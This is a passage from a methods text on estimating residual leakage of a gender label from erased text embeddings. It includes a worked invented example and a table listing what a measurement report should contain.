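Without assumptions about the shape of the leak, no sample can give an upper limit on its size below H(Y). For example, suppose a coordinate is divided into 10 million equally likely stripes, and each stripe is given a random label. The stripe determines the label, so the leakage is the full H(Y). But among 4,000 texts, fewer than one pair on average falls into the same stripe, so the labels look like shuffled ones. To rule this out, the analyst has to assume that nearby vectors have similar label probabilities.

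There is reason to expect a small leak in the invented case. By the formula at the start of this section, an eraser fitted to 200,000 vectors should leave about 0.003 bits if the developer's biographies resemble those of the makers. The procedure would detect a leak of that size in only about 6 percent of samples.

### What a report should contain

The table gives the information a reader needs to judge or repeat the measurement, with the entries for the invented case.

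| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | 4,000 biographies, one per person and author, not used to fit the eraser or train the probe |
| Class counts | 1,200 women, 2,800 men |
| H(Y) | 0.881 bits |
| Estimator | Plug-in estimate on the log-odds of a logistic regression trained on 6,000 other texts |
| Settings | 10 equal-count bins, chosen in advance; 5 to 80 bins gave p-values from 0.25 to 0.56 |
| Estimate and units | 0.0014 bits, with no bias correction |
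| Baseline | 999 shuffles of individual labels; average 0.0016 bits, 95th percentile 0.0031 bits, p = 0.56 |
| Interval | 0 to 0.013 bits (95 percent, one-sided), for gradual leaks along one direction |
| Detection limit | 0.018 bits in 80 percent of runs, for the same kind of leak; a difference in width of 0.31 bits went undetected |

For Ross's estimator, the report should give k, the scaling of the coordinates, the size of any added noise, and whether the software replaces negative values with zero. For data with several texts per author, it should also give the number of authors in each class and explain how the analyst shuffled them.
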